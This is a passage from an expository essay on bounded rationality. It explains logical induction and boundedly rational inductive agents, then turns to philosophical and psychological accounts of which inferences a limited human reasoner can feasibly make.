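| Only ψ true | $10 | $5 |
| Neither true | $0 | −$5 |

When the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", it rules out the world where both sentences are false. The trader is then at least $5 ahead in every remaining world, even if the axioms can never settle which of the two sentences is true.

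### Traders and exploitation

For each day, a trader supplies a trading strategy, which is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into a number of shares to buy or sell. The formula can add and multiply prices, take the larger of two quantities, and divide by quantities that aren't close to zero. All such formulas are continuous, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order.

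Garrabrant and colleagues require trades to vary continuously with prices because some sentences refer to their own prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents, χ is true and a share is worth $1, so a trader should buy. At 50 cents or more, χ is false and a trader should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, they would profit at every possible price. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 50 must do neither at some price in between.

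Traders also have limited time. A trader is efficiently computable if it can write down its strategy for day *n* in a number of steps that is polynomial in *n*. The limit depends on the day number itself, not on how many digits it has, so a trader allowed *n*³ steps could use a million steps on day 100.

Let *T*ᵢ be the trader's order on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives. In a world *W*, the orders up to day *n* have a total value *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ), which is the trader's profit or loss if *W* is the true world. Now collect these totals for every day and every world open on that day:

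{ *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) : *n* ≥ 1, *W* open on day *n* }

The trader exploits the reasoner if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. If no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner, its sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

For example, suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10, the trader is never more than $4.50 down in any open world. From then on, it is 50 cents ahead on every share, so it has gained $500 by day 1,000, and its gains keep growing without limit. If the process never published the sentence, the trader's possible losses would also grow without limit, so it would not exploit the reasoner.

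The criterion is more lenient than a ban on Dutch books, because a reasoner can suffer any number of guaranteed losses as long as no efficient trader can make them add up without limit. It is also stricter in one respect, because a trader can exploit the reasoner through gains that are merely possible. Suppose that the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, and that its price falls towards zero. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another when the price has fallen to 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. But in the open worlds where φ is true, it would own more and more shares worth $1 each, so it would exploit the reasoner even though the shares would never pay out. A logical inductor's price for such a sentence therefore cannot approach zero or, by a similar argument, $1.

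### A price that never settles

Suppose that the price of φ keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader can profit from this without knowing anything about φ. It holds at most one share. When the price is below 45 cents, it buys part of the share it lacks, and the part rises steadily from nothing at 45 cents to all of it at 40 cents or less. When the price is above 55 cents, it sells part of what it holds, rising from nothing at 55 cents to all of it at 60 cents or more. If *H* is its holding and *b* and *s* are these two fractions, it orders

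(1 − *H*) × *b* − *H* × *s*

shares, where a negative number means a sale. The table follows it through one swing of the price.

| Day | Price | Order | Shares held | Total if φ is false | Total if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50¢ | none | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 42¢ | buys 0.6 | 0.6 | −$0.25 | $0.35 |
| 3 | 38¢ | buys 0.4 | 1 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| 4 | 50¢ | none | 1 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| 5 | 57¢ | sells 0.4 | 0.6 | −$0.18 | $0.42 |
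| 6 | 62¢ | sells 0.6 | 0 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

After six days, the trader has made about 20 cents whether φ is true or false. It buys each share for less than 45 cents and sells it for more than 55 cents, so it earns at least 10 cents each time the price completes a swing. Because it never holds more than one share, it can never be down by more than 45 cents. If the swings continue forever, its gains grow without limit, however long it has to wait between them.

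The limit on its holding is essential. Suppose it instead bought a whole share at 40 cents on every day of low prices and sold them all when the price reached 60 cents. If prices first stayed low for ten days, it would spend $4 and make a $2 profit. If they next stayed low for a hundred days, it would spend $40, and just before selling it would be $38 down in a world where φ is false. If they then stayed low for a thousand days, it would be $378 down just before selling. It would profit from every swing, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not exploit the reasoner.

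A similar trader can exploit any price that does not converge. If a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has no limit, there are two levels such that the sequence falls below the lower one and rises above the higher one infinitely often. The trader needs only those two levels and the rule above. Its formula for day *n* contains about *n* copies of the rule, one for each day's effect on its holding, so it can write the formula in polynomial time. Nobody has to know the levels in advance, because the criterion requires that no such trader can exploit the reasoner. The price that a logical inductor gives to any sentence φ must therefore converge to a limit, *P*∞(φ).

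### Coherence and timely belief

The limiting prices are coherent. Suppose that the deductive process eventually closes exactly those worlds that are inconsistent with some set of axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that:

- *P*∞(φ) = 1 if the axioms prove φ
- *P*∞(φ) = 0 if the axioms refute φ
- *P*∞(φ or ψ) = *P*∞(φ) + *P*∞(ψ) if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true

Each proof describes a trader that would exploit any violation. For the last condition, suppose that the prices of φ and ψ settle at 30 and 40 cents, but that of "φ or ψ" settles at 80 cents. Once the deductive process has ruled out that both are true, a trader can sell a share of "φ or ψ" and buy one share each of φ and ψ. The shares cancel out in every open world, so the trader keeps 10 cents, and it can repeat the trade every day.

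Coherence in the limit is not hard to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski also achieves it, and that a program could eventually get every theorem right by pricing all sentences at $0 and raising each one to $1 when it finds a proof. They think logical inductors are attractive mainly because their probabilities become reasonable before proofs are found.

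The central result of this kind is called provability induction. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of theorems, and suppose that some program can write down the *n*th one in time polynomial in *n*. Then *P*ₙ(φₙ), the reasoner's price for the *n*th theorem on day *n*, approaches $1 as *n* grows. If the program writes down refutable sentences instead, the prices approach zero.

The time limit applies only to writing the sentences, and proving them can take much longer. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The axioms can't prove this in general, but they can prove it for any particular input by tracing the program's run. Let φₙ say that the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2, and suppose that the run takes 10ⁿ days. The deductive process confirms φ₆ only after a million days, and each later sentence takes ten times as long as the last. A logical inductor will nevertheless come to believe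 φₙ by day *n*. If its price for φₙ on day *n* were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved claim after checking enough of the earlier ones.

A logical inductor's prices also come to reflect relationships between sentences that it cannot yet decide. Suppose the axioms prove, for each input, that exactly one of the three outputs occurs, but finding out which takes too long. As *n* grows, the day-*n* prices of the three possible outputs for input *n* approach a total of $1. If the total were $1.20 infinitely often, a trader could sell one share in each output, later pay out $1, and keep 20 cents each time.

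Another theorem covers sequences of claims that certain digits of pi are 7s, where the digits are so remote that the reasoner cannot compute them in time. If no efficient rule, even one that uses the reasoner's own prices, can pick out claims that are true more or less than a tenth of the time, then *P*ₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.1. This agrees with the woman's judgement that a $100 bet on a remote digit is worth $10. It does not imply that she must price the billionth digit at one in ten on any particular day, because the theorem applies only to the later members of a sequence.

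A logical inductor need not become certain of a general claim as it checks more and more examples. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms cannot prove it, the price of the conjecture will settle below $1, even though the deductive process eventually confirms it for each even number. This limitation comes from using a program. Mercier and colleagues show that if a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic always treated a general claim as the limit of its instances, it would give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood. A theorem of Alfred Tarski's implies that no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no program can compute one.

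All these guarantees concern what happens eventually, and so does the criterion itself. If two computable sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. This is mainly because finitely many days of trading can change a trader's total by only a finite amount, which doesn't affect whether its gains are bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a logical inductor that remains one even if someone sets all its prices to zero on day 23. A reasoner could also price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for its first million days and still qualify if it reasoned well enough afterwards.

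### An algorithm that satisfies the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a program whose prices satisfy the criterion. Their program combines all the efficient traders into one trading firm, then chooses prices from which the firm can gain almost nothing.

To list the efficient traders, the algorithm goes through every pair of a computer program and a polynomial. For each pair, it runs the program on input *n* for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the result is a valid strategy, the trader uses it as its order for day *n*. Otherwise, the trader does nothing. Every efficient trader appears on this list because some polynomial allows its program enough steps to finish.

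Some of these traders would take unlimited risks, so the firm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Before each order, it works out how much the copy could lose in each world that is still open. If a copy with a $10 budget is already $8 down in some world and today's order could lose another $4 there, the firm halves the order. If a trader exploits the reasoner, its losses have some limit, so the firm never has to reduce the orders of a copy with a large enough budget, and that copy exploits the reasoner too.

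The firm then multiplies the orders from the copy of trader *k* that has budget *b* by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds up the results. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so the firm deals with only finitely many traders at a time. These weights ensure that the firm can never lose more than $2, while still giving it a fixed share of each copy's gains. For example, the copy of trader 10 with a $5 budget has a weight of 1/32,768, so if it gained $1 million, the firm would receive about $30 from it and lose at most $2 on the others. So if any efficient trader could make unlimited gains, the firm could too.

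The program sets the day's prices using the firm's formula, which gives the firm's trades at any prices. This is easy when there is only one sentence to price. If the firm would buy at 30 cents and sell at 70 cents, the program picks a price in between at which the firm does neither, which must exist because the formula is continuous. If the firm would buy at every price, the program sets the price at $1, where buying cannot make a profit. If the firm would sell at every price, the program sets the price at zero.

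With many sentences, the price of one can affect the firm's orders for another, so the program must set all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. This adjustment is continuous. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a solid cube of any dimension to itself leaves at least one point unmoved, so the adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain in any world.

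The program may be unable to write these exact prices as fractions, so it searches through lists of fractions until it finds one from which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* in any world. Over all days, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so it does not exploit the reasoner. Therefore, no efficient trader does either.

### Running time

The program always finishes each day's work, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not give its running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists the traders and the fractions. As described, the program searches for prices by brute force. For each candidate list, it checks the firm's result for every way of making the traded sentences true or false, and with only 100 sentences there are about 10³⁰ ways. They describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but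 ultimately impractical", and add that it does not use its resources efficiently or choose what to think about.

A faster program could satisfy the same criterion, but no program could remove the uncertainty about when a logical inductor's prices become reliable. Suppose that some computable rule gave, for each theorem and each margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. One could then test whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for a day on which the price of φ is outside some margin, even though the day the rule gives for that margin has passed. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. The two searches would therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible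 for any theory strong enough to describe computer programs.

Mercier and colleagues object to relying on probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit. Statisticians often use results that hold only for unlimited data, but they know how quickly the errors shrink. Without such a rate, Mercier and colleagues write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They are criticizing a single assignment of probabilities, but the objection applies equally to the limiting prices of a logical inductor. It also applies to provability induction, since Garrabrant and colleagues put no bound on the day *N* after which the timely beliefs begin. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a related criticism, that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no usable estimate of how much computation such a reasoner needs for a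 task.

### Why "polynomial" is not essential

The construction works for any class of traders that a program can list and run, not only polynomial-time ones. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a stricter limit, such as a constant multiple of *n*² steps, would produce "dumber" inductors that run faster, and a looser limit would produce smarter ones that run slower. They use polynomial time partly because it is convenient. For instance, if a program can write the *n*th theorem in polynomial time, it can also write the 2*n*th or the *n*²th. Provability induction therefore applies to these faster sequences too, so it doesn't matter much that the theorem compares the *n*th sentence with the *n*th day. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, also say that polynomial time "is not crucial to the definition".

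Changing the class of traders changes the guarantees. If traders had only *n*² steps, the reasoner would have to learn only the patterns that a program can write down in about that time.

The self-referring sentences show that some limit on traders' computing time is necessary. Let χₙ be "the price of χₙ on day *n* is below 50 cents". Because a program computes the reasoner's prices, a trader with unlimited time could run the same program in advance to find out whether χₙ is true. If it is true, the trader buys a share for less than 50 cents, and if it is false, the trader sells one for at least 50 cents. The trader then waits for the deductive process to publish the answer, and repeats. It gains at least 50 cents each time and never risks more than 50 cents at once. The continuity requirement does not prevent this, because the trader's order is a fixed number that does not depend on the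 day's prices. Every computable reasoner can therefore be exploited by some computable trader, at least if the deductive process can prove facts about programs.

For the same reason, a reasoner cannot be a logical inductor if polynomial-time traders can calculate its prices. It has to do more computation than the traders it withstands, and whoever applies the criterion must decide how much weaker those traders should be.

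### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor produces probabilities but does not act on them. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report that choosing the action with the highest expected utility under those probabilities fails, because it is hard to say what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An agent that never takes an option gets no evidence about the reward it would have received. They therefore develop a separate criterion for choices, which uses only the rewards that the agent actually receives.

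The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those computable within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for taking it.

The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, it must have grounds for rejecting any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. The agent tests such a hypothesis by following it in some rounds and keeping a running total of the rewards minus the promises. If the agent rejects the hypothesis in infinitely many rounds, this total must fall without limit over those rounds.

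Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure reward *x*, which varies from round to round, or bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly *x*. The reward always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's total stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least *x* from some point on. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn the larger of *x* and 0.5 on average. It must therefore take the sure reward in almost all rounds where *x* is above 0.5, and the bet in almost all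 rounds where *x* is below 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.4 loses 0.5 every time it wins, and soon cannot afford to bid. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(*ni*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. The allowances for any one hypothesis add up to infinity, so it can always bid again eventually. But the total paid out in each round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run.

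Unlike the algorithm for logical induction, this one has a definite running time. If the hypotheses need at most about *g*(*t*) steps in round *t*, the agent needs about *g*(*t*) steps multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no such agent can run in only *g*(*t*) steps.

The agent also does at least as well in the long run as it would by playing safe. If every round offers an option that guarantees at least a certain reward, and an efficient hypothesis can identify both the option and the guarantee, the agent's average reward will be at least the average guarantee. This holds even where a logically omniscient agent would face a contradiction. Suppose an agent can take 50 cents, or open a box that contains $1 if its own program chooses the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent would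 know which option it was going to choose, and would therefore know that the other was worth more. The agent that Oesterheld and colleagues describe learns from its rewards to take the 50 cents in almost every round.

When two of these agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the result that Russell and Subramanian cite, players with limited memory cooperate because they care about their total reward over many rounds, whereas here each agent tries only to maximise its reward in the current round. The theorem shows that suitable agents exist for each such pattern, but it does not show that any two agents will end up cooperating.

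Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their approach with bounded optimality, which moves the problem from the agent to its designer. A bounded-optimal program may be very hard to find. Their auction works for any series of decisions, but its agent is certain to behave reasonably only in the limit. They think no theory can determine how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture today. They leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion would also make the agent's estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are.

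## Which inferences are feasible for a given reasoner

The definition of a logical inductor fixes in advance how much computing the traders may do. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for a particular person, but two standards of rationality require a way to separate what she can infer from what she can't. Cherniak's norm of pragmatic rationality requires her to make the useful inferences that are feasible for her, and resource-rational analysis compares the methods that her brain can carry out. Polynomial time doesn't separate them, because it describes how the work grows as problems get larger, not whether a particular person can finish a piece of reasoning in the next minute.

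To answer Dennett's question about how rational someone must be to have beliefs, Cherniak relied on what we know about which inferences people find hard and how their memories work.

### Ordering inferences by difficulty

Cherniak compares two inferences in formal logic. The easy one goes from *p* → *q* ("if *p* then *q*") to ¬*q* → ¬*p* ("if not *q* then not *p*"), as when someone infers from "if it rains, the dam will break" that if the dam does not break, it is not raining. The hard one goes from

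∃*x*∀*y*(*Fx* → *Gy*)

to

∀*x* *Fx* → ∀*x* *Gx*

Let *F* mean "has paid" and *G* mean "may go in". The premise is that there is some person such that, if she has paid, everyone may go in. The conclusion is that if everyone has paid, everyone may go in. This follows because, if everyone has paid, that person has paid too. Many people will find this wording easier than the symbols, so a full ordering would have to consider how a problem is presented as well as its logical form.

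With such an ordering, an observer can predict which conclusions a person is likely to draw, not merely that she will draw some. But the observer must not rely on their own sense of what is obvious. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, suggests that one reason philosophers have often denied that people make obvious logical mistakes is that they assumed what was obvious to them was obvious to everyone.

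Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* reports a puzzle that the psychologists Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich gave to students in a study published in 2002. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? Eighty-six per cent of the students answered that this could not be determined.

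The answer is yes. If Kate is married, then Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at a married person. If she is unmarried, she is looking at George, who is married. Each step is very easy, so the difficulty of a deduction is not just the sum of the difficulties of its steps. The students apparently did not think to consider the two possibilities for Kate separately, and Hoek believes that all of them could have done so if prompted.

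The time available can also affect how people reason. *Prototypicality and Deductive Reasoning* investigates whether people judge a proof by trying it out on an example, and prefer a typical example to an arbitrary one. If they do, the choice of example should affect their judgements of valid and invalid inferences differently. This pattern did not appear in reaction times in the first experiment. In the second, which limited the subjects' time, it seemed to appear in their confidence on the first trial. The proposed explanation is that people switch to a "quick and dirty" method when they are short of time. The evidence is slight, but if the explanation is right, one ordering of inferences won't be enough, because people use different methods when they are in a hurry.

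### Active and inactive beliefs

A person may miss an easy conclusion because she does not have all its premises in mind. Cherniak explains this with a model of memory that psychologists had used for about a century. Active memory contains whatever she is thinking about now, consciously or not. It has room for about six items, such as randomly chosen words, and she loses an item within half a minute unless she repeats it. (The psychologist Nelson Cowan later put the number closer to four.) Long-term memory has no practical limit and contains almost all her beliefs, but she has to recall a belief to active memory before she can reason from it, compare it with others or act on it.

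Suppose Jones proves that *a* = *b* and, much later in the same long derivation, that *b* = *c*. He would agree to either if asked. Yet he might wonder whether *a* = *c* and be unable to find out, because he is not thinking about both results when the question comes up.

In another of Cherniak's examples, Smith wants to know whether a gasoline tank is empty, so he looks inside, holding a lit match nearby to see better. He knows that a flame can ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame, and he does not want to die. Cherniak explains the mistake by comparing long-term memory to a filing system in which each file is a set of beliefs that a person tends to recall together. Smith has filed the fact that flames ignite gasoline under "means of ignition" and the fact that his match has a flame under "means of illumination". Because he wanted light, he searched only the second file.

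Cherniak finds the same kind of lapse in science. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. But they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing. According to Cherniak, they had filed the first fact with practical advice about contamination and the second with microbiological theory. This example involves more than a missed deduction, because the two facts imply only that bacteria do not grow where moulds cause clear spots. The idea that the moulds release a substance is a further hypothesis.

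Cherniak argues against saying that Smith did not really believe, at the fatal moment, that his match had a flame. We would then have to say that a person temporarily lost a belief every time he failed to act on it and later acted on it again. Someone who seems to have held one belief for years would turn out to have been changing his mind constantly.

Cherniak concludes that beliefs must meet a stricter standard while they are active together. Suppose a man believes that his trumpet playing will anger his landlord. If he is thinking of this and also of the fact that he is playing now, it would be very strange if he could not conclude that the landlord will be angry. If he has not thought of the two beliefs together, missing the conclusion is a much less serious failure.

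Cherniak thinks the stricter standard applies to any creature with this kind of memory, not just to humans. Inactive beliefs do not interact, so conflicts and missed conclusions accumulate among them. The creature can deal with these only while it is thinking about the beliefs concerned. If it reasoned no better then than at other times, it would soon be too irrational to count as having beliefs at all. The psychologist William McGuire tested experimentally for a related "Socratic effect", in which merely asking people to state related beliefs leads them to make those beliefs more consistent.

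Dividing beliefs into compartments can help a person reason when she has limited time. Someone with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs of them, far too many to check for conflicts and useful conclusions. If she divides them into 100 compartments of 100 beliefs and checks only the pairs within each compartment, she has 495,000 pairs to check, or about one per cent of the total. She misses any conflict or conclusion that depends on the other pairs, so she needs to keep beliefs together if they are likely to matter to one another. Which beliefs those are depends partly on what she wants to know.

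Cherniak describes several ways that organizing beliefs into compartments can go wrong. With no compartments, a person takes too long to find the beliefs she needs. With too many small ones, her beliefs break up into unrelated fragments, and with a few large, sharply separated ones, she begins to resemble someone with a split personality. Even a moderate number won't help if the beliefs within each are unrelated. He concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality", though he does not claim that people's compartments are the best possible.

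### How easy steps lead back to closure

Once we have an ordering of inferences, it is natural to require a believer to make at least the easiest ones. This seems modest, but the requirement applies again to each conclusion she draws:

1. If a sentence follows by an easy step from things a person believes, she believes that sentence too.
2. A finite chain of easy steps leads from her beliefs to each of their logical consequences.
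3. Therefore, she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs.

Premise 2 is true for first-order logic, because a few simple rules are enough to prove everything that follows from a set of first-order sentences. By premise 1, she believes whatever follows from her beliefs by one easy step, then whatever follows from that by another, and so on to the end of a proof of any length. If the requirement is instead that she *ought* to believe whatever follows by an easy step from what she ought to believe, the same reasoning shows that she ought to believe every consequence.

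The minimal inference condition avoids this result because it requires only that a believer make some inferences. The problem arises if we try to make the condition more precise by listing inferences that every believer must always make.

Hoek describes a quicker way to reach the same conclusion. Many theories of belief, including Hintikka's, treat two sentences as expressing the same belief if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. King William of England believed that England could avoid war with France. Whenever that is true, England could also avoid nuclear war with France. On these theories, therefore, his belief is the same as the belief that England could avoid war and could avoid nuclear war. Anyone who believes a conjunction surely believes both parts, so King William believed that England could avoid nuclear war, although he had never heard of nuclear weapons. The same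 argument works for any belief and any consequence of it, so the easy rule that takes a conjunction to its parts is enough to bring back logical omniscience.

### Charging for each step

Premise 1 doesn't account for the time and effort that even easy steps take. A person who can take any one of them may be unable to take a thousand. Smets and Solaki build this limit into a formal logic in *The effort of reasoning*. The reasoner starts with a limited capacity for each resource, such as time or memory, and each rule of inference uses a certain amount of each. She can apply a rule only if she knows it and has enough of every resource left, and applying it reduces her remaining capacity by the amount used.

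They illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. Anna and Ben both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, and asks each of them whether they know if they are muddy. Both say no. Anna can now work out that she is muddy, because if she were clean, Ben would have seen no mud and known that he was muddy.

Anna starts with two pieces of knowledge: "if I am clean, Ben will not say no" and "Ben said no". The rule of transposition turns the first into "if Ben says no, I am muddy". Modus ponens then gives "I am muddy". Smets and Solaki assign these numbers:

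| | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's capacity | 5 | 7 |
| Cost of transposition | 5 | 2 |
| Capacity left | 0 | 5 |
| Cost of modus ponens | 2 | 2 |

After transposing, Anna has no time for modus ponens, although it is the easier rule. She knows that she is muddy if Ben says no, and she knows that he said no, but she does not conclude that she is muddy. Premise 1 is therefore false in this model, because whether she takes an easy step depends on how much time she has already used.

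The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on what counts as one step. If Anna also knew modus tollens, the rule that goes from "if *A* then *B*" and "not *B*" to "not *A*", she could go straight from her two pieces of knowledge to "I am not clean". If applying this rule took 4 units of time and 3 of memory, she would finish with time to spare. The model also subtracts memory in the same way as time, although a person can clear her active memory and use it again.

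A limit on Anna's reasoning resources determines how far she could get but not which steps she ought to take. She would stay within the limit even if she used all her resources on conclusions such as "Ben is muddy and Ben is muddy". To criticise her for this, we need a standard of usefulness, such as the one in pragmatic rationality or bounded optimality.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

We can also avoid the collapse by keeping premise 1 but applying it only to steps that take no effort. Any number of these steps together still takes no effort, so we have to make sure that they never lead to remote conclusions. The step from a conjunction to one of its parts is safe, because repeating it gives only smaller parts of the same conjunction. If Jill believes that tigers and zebras are striped, she surely already believes that tigers are striped.

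Hoek wants to find other steps of this kind but doubts that the form of sentences will identify them. It is unclear, for example, whether going from "*A* or *B*" to "*B* or *A*" is such a step. Someone who believes it is 8:30 pm seems to believe automatically that it is evening, although the two sentences have no simple relationship in form.

Hoek proposes that every belief answers a particular question. A question divides the possibilities into groups, one for each complete answer. "What date is it?" has a group for each date, while "What month is it?" puts all the dates in a month into one group. The question about the month is part of the question about the date, because the date determines the month.

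Now let *A* be an answer to question *Q*, and *B* an answer to question *R*. The belief that *A* contains the belief that *B* if two conditions hold:

- *R* is part of *Q*, so that every group in *R* is made up of whole groups in *Q*.
- *A* entails *B*, so that *B* is true in every possibility in which *A* is true.

The direct consequences of a belief are the beliefs it contains. Someone who believes that it is 13 March, as an answer to "What date is it?", must therefore also believe that it is March. More generally, a person's view on a question has to match her views on every part of that question.

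This blocks both routes to omniscience. A part of a part of a question is also a part of that question, so a chain of direct steps never leads outside the question it started from. "Will there be war with France?" does not contain "Will there be nuclear war with France?", because it does not separate nuclear war from other kinds of war. So the belief that England will avoid war differs from the belief that it will avoid both war and nuclear war, and William could have the first without the second, although the two are true in the same circumstances.

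A person draws new conclusions by asking new questions. In one of Hoek's examples, Cob believes that Hob is five foot five and that Nob is five foot six, but he has never thought about their heights together. "Nob is taller than Hob" is not part of either belief, because each belief answers a question about only one of the men. When Cob asks "How tall are Hob and Nob?", his answer has to match his views on the two smaller questions. The only answer that does is five foot five for Hob and five foot six for Nob, so he now believes that Nob is taller, although he has received no new information about either man.

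On this account, a person can miss a conclusion for three reasons. She may lack a concept needed to ask the question, as William did. The question may be too large for her, as when a visitor knows several short walks through a city but cannot combine them to find the quickest way back to the hotel. Or the question may not occur to her, which is how Hoek explains the marriage puzzle. The students needed to ask whether Kate was married, but they may have thought the question irrelevant because nobody had told them the answer.

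Hoek calls the resulting structure a web of questions. Beliefs about the ages of Alice and Bob must agree on Bob's age with beliefs about the ages of Bob and Carmen, and a change in one belief can spread through a chain of overlapping questions. The web can still contain less obvious conflicts, as when someone believes that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob, and that Cob is taller than Hob. Any two of these beliefs share a question about one man's height and don't disagree about it, but the three cannot all be true. Hoek compares this with an Escher print in which each small region looks possible but the whole is not.

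### The price of free steps

This theory is stricter than Cherniak's about some of the lapses that compartments were meant to explain. Suppose the man below the dam believes "it is raining" and "either it is not raining or the dam will break". The second belief answers the combined question "Is it raining, and will the dam break?", which has four complete answers.

| Possible answer | Belief that rules it out |
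|---|---|
| Raining, dam breaks | None |
| Raining, dam holds | Either it is not raining or the dam will break |
| Not raining, dam breaks | It is raining |
| Not raining, dam holds | It is raining |

His view on the combined question must take account of both beliefs, because that question includes "Is it raining?" Only the first answer is consistent with both, so he must already believe that the dam will break. Hoek accepts that, in general, any minimally rational person who believes both *A* and "not *A* or *B*" also believes *B*.

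For Cherniak, whether the man draws this conclusion depends on whether the two beliefs are active at the same time. Hoek's condition applies whether or not they are, so the mathematician who has proved both *p* and "not *p* or *q*" cannot overlook *q*. Hoek could say that an ordinary "if" sentence means something different from "not *A* or *B*", but people also forget to combine "either … or" beliefs with what else they know. Hoek rejects theories that divide the mind into compartments with separate, possibly contradictory beliefs, and thinks these divisions may occur only in unusual cases, such as people with split brains.

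The definition of a part also implies that some difficult calculations take no effort. Suppose an archivist knows that she has 347 boxes and that each contains 89 letters, and thinks about both facts together. The number of boxes and the number of letters in each settle the total, so "How many letters are there?" is part of her combined question. She must therefore already believe that there are 30,883 letters. But most people would still have to multiply. Hoek could reply that she has not fully asked the combined question until she has done the multiplication. In that case, the inference takes no effort only because the effort of multiplying now counts as part of asking the question. Hoek agrees that asking a question takes effort, and that larger questions take more, but leaves open how to measure it.

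Goldbach's conjecture is a harder case. If the truths of arithmetic are the same in every possibility, the conjecture is true in all of them or false in all of them. The question "Is Goldbach's conjecture true?" then puts every possibility into a single group. Such a question is part of every other question, so anyone who believes anything must already believe the correct answer. Hoek says that the theory lets us "begin to see, faintly" how someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing that there are infinitely many primes. One way to complete this explanation would be to include possibilities in which arithmetic is different. But philosophers usually define such possibilities as sets of sentences, and Hoek aims to explain minimal rationality without relying on the form of sentences.

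### What evidence could fix the line

Psychologists have found that people have more difficulty with modus tollens than with modus ponens. Smets and Solaki say that such results support ranking rules by difficulty but do not yet give a number for the effort each rule takes. They suggest choosing a measure of an inference's complexity, such as the number of connectives or different simple sentences in it, and then using people's performance to work out how much effort each unit of complexity adds. Pupil size and eye movements might also show how much effort a person is making.

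Hints and reminders could help distinguish different kinds of failure. If people solve the marriage puzzle as soon as someone asks them to consider whether Kate is married, they could make the inference but did not think of the right question. If Smith puts out his match when someone mentions that flames ignite gasoline, he could reason from that fact but had not recalled it.

Practice may shift any boundary that such experiments establish between feasible and infeasible inferences. Hoek mentions trainee taxi drivers in London, who study for three or four years until they can quickly work out the fastest route between any two places. Researchers found that part of the hippocampus, a region of the brain involved in memory, had grown in the trainees who succeeded.

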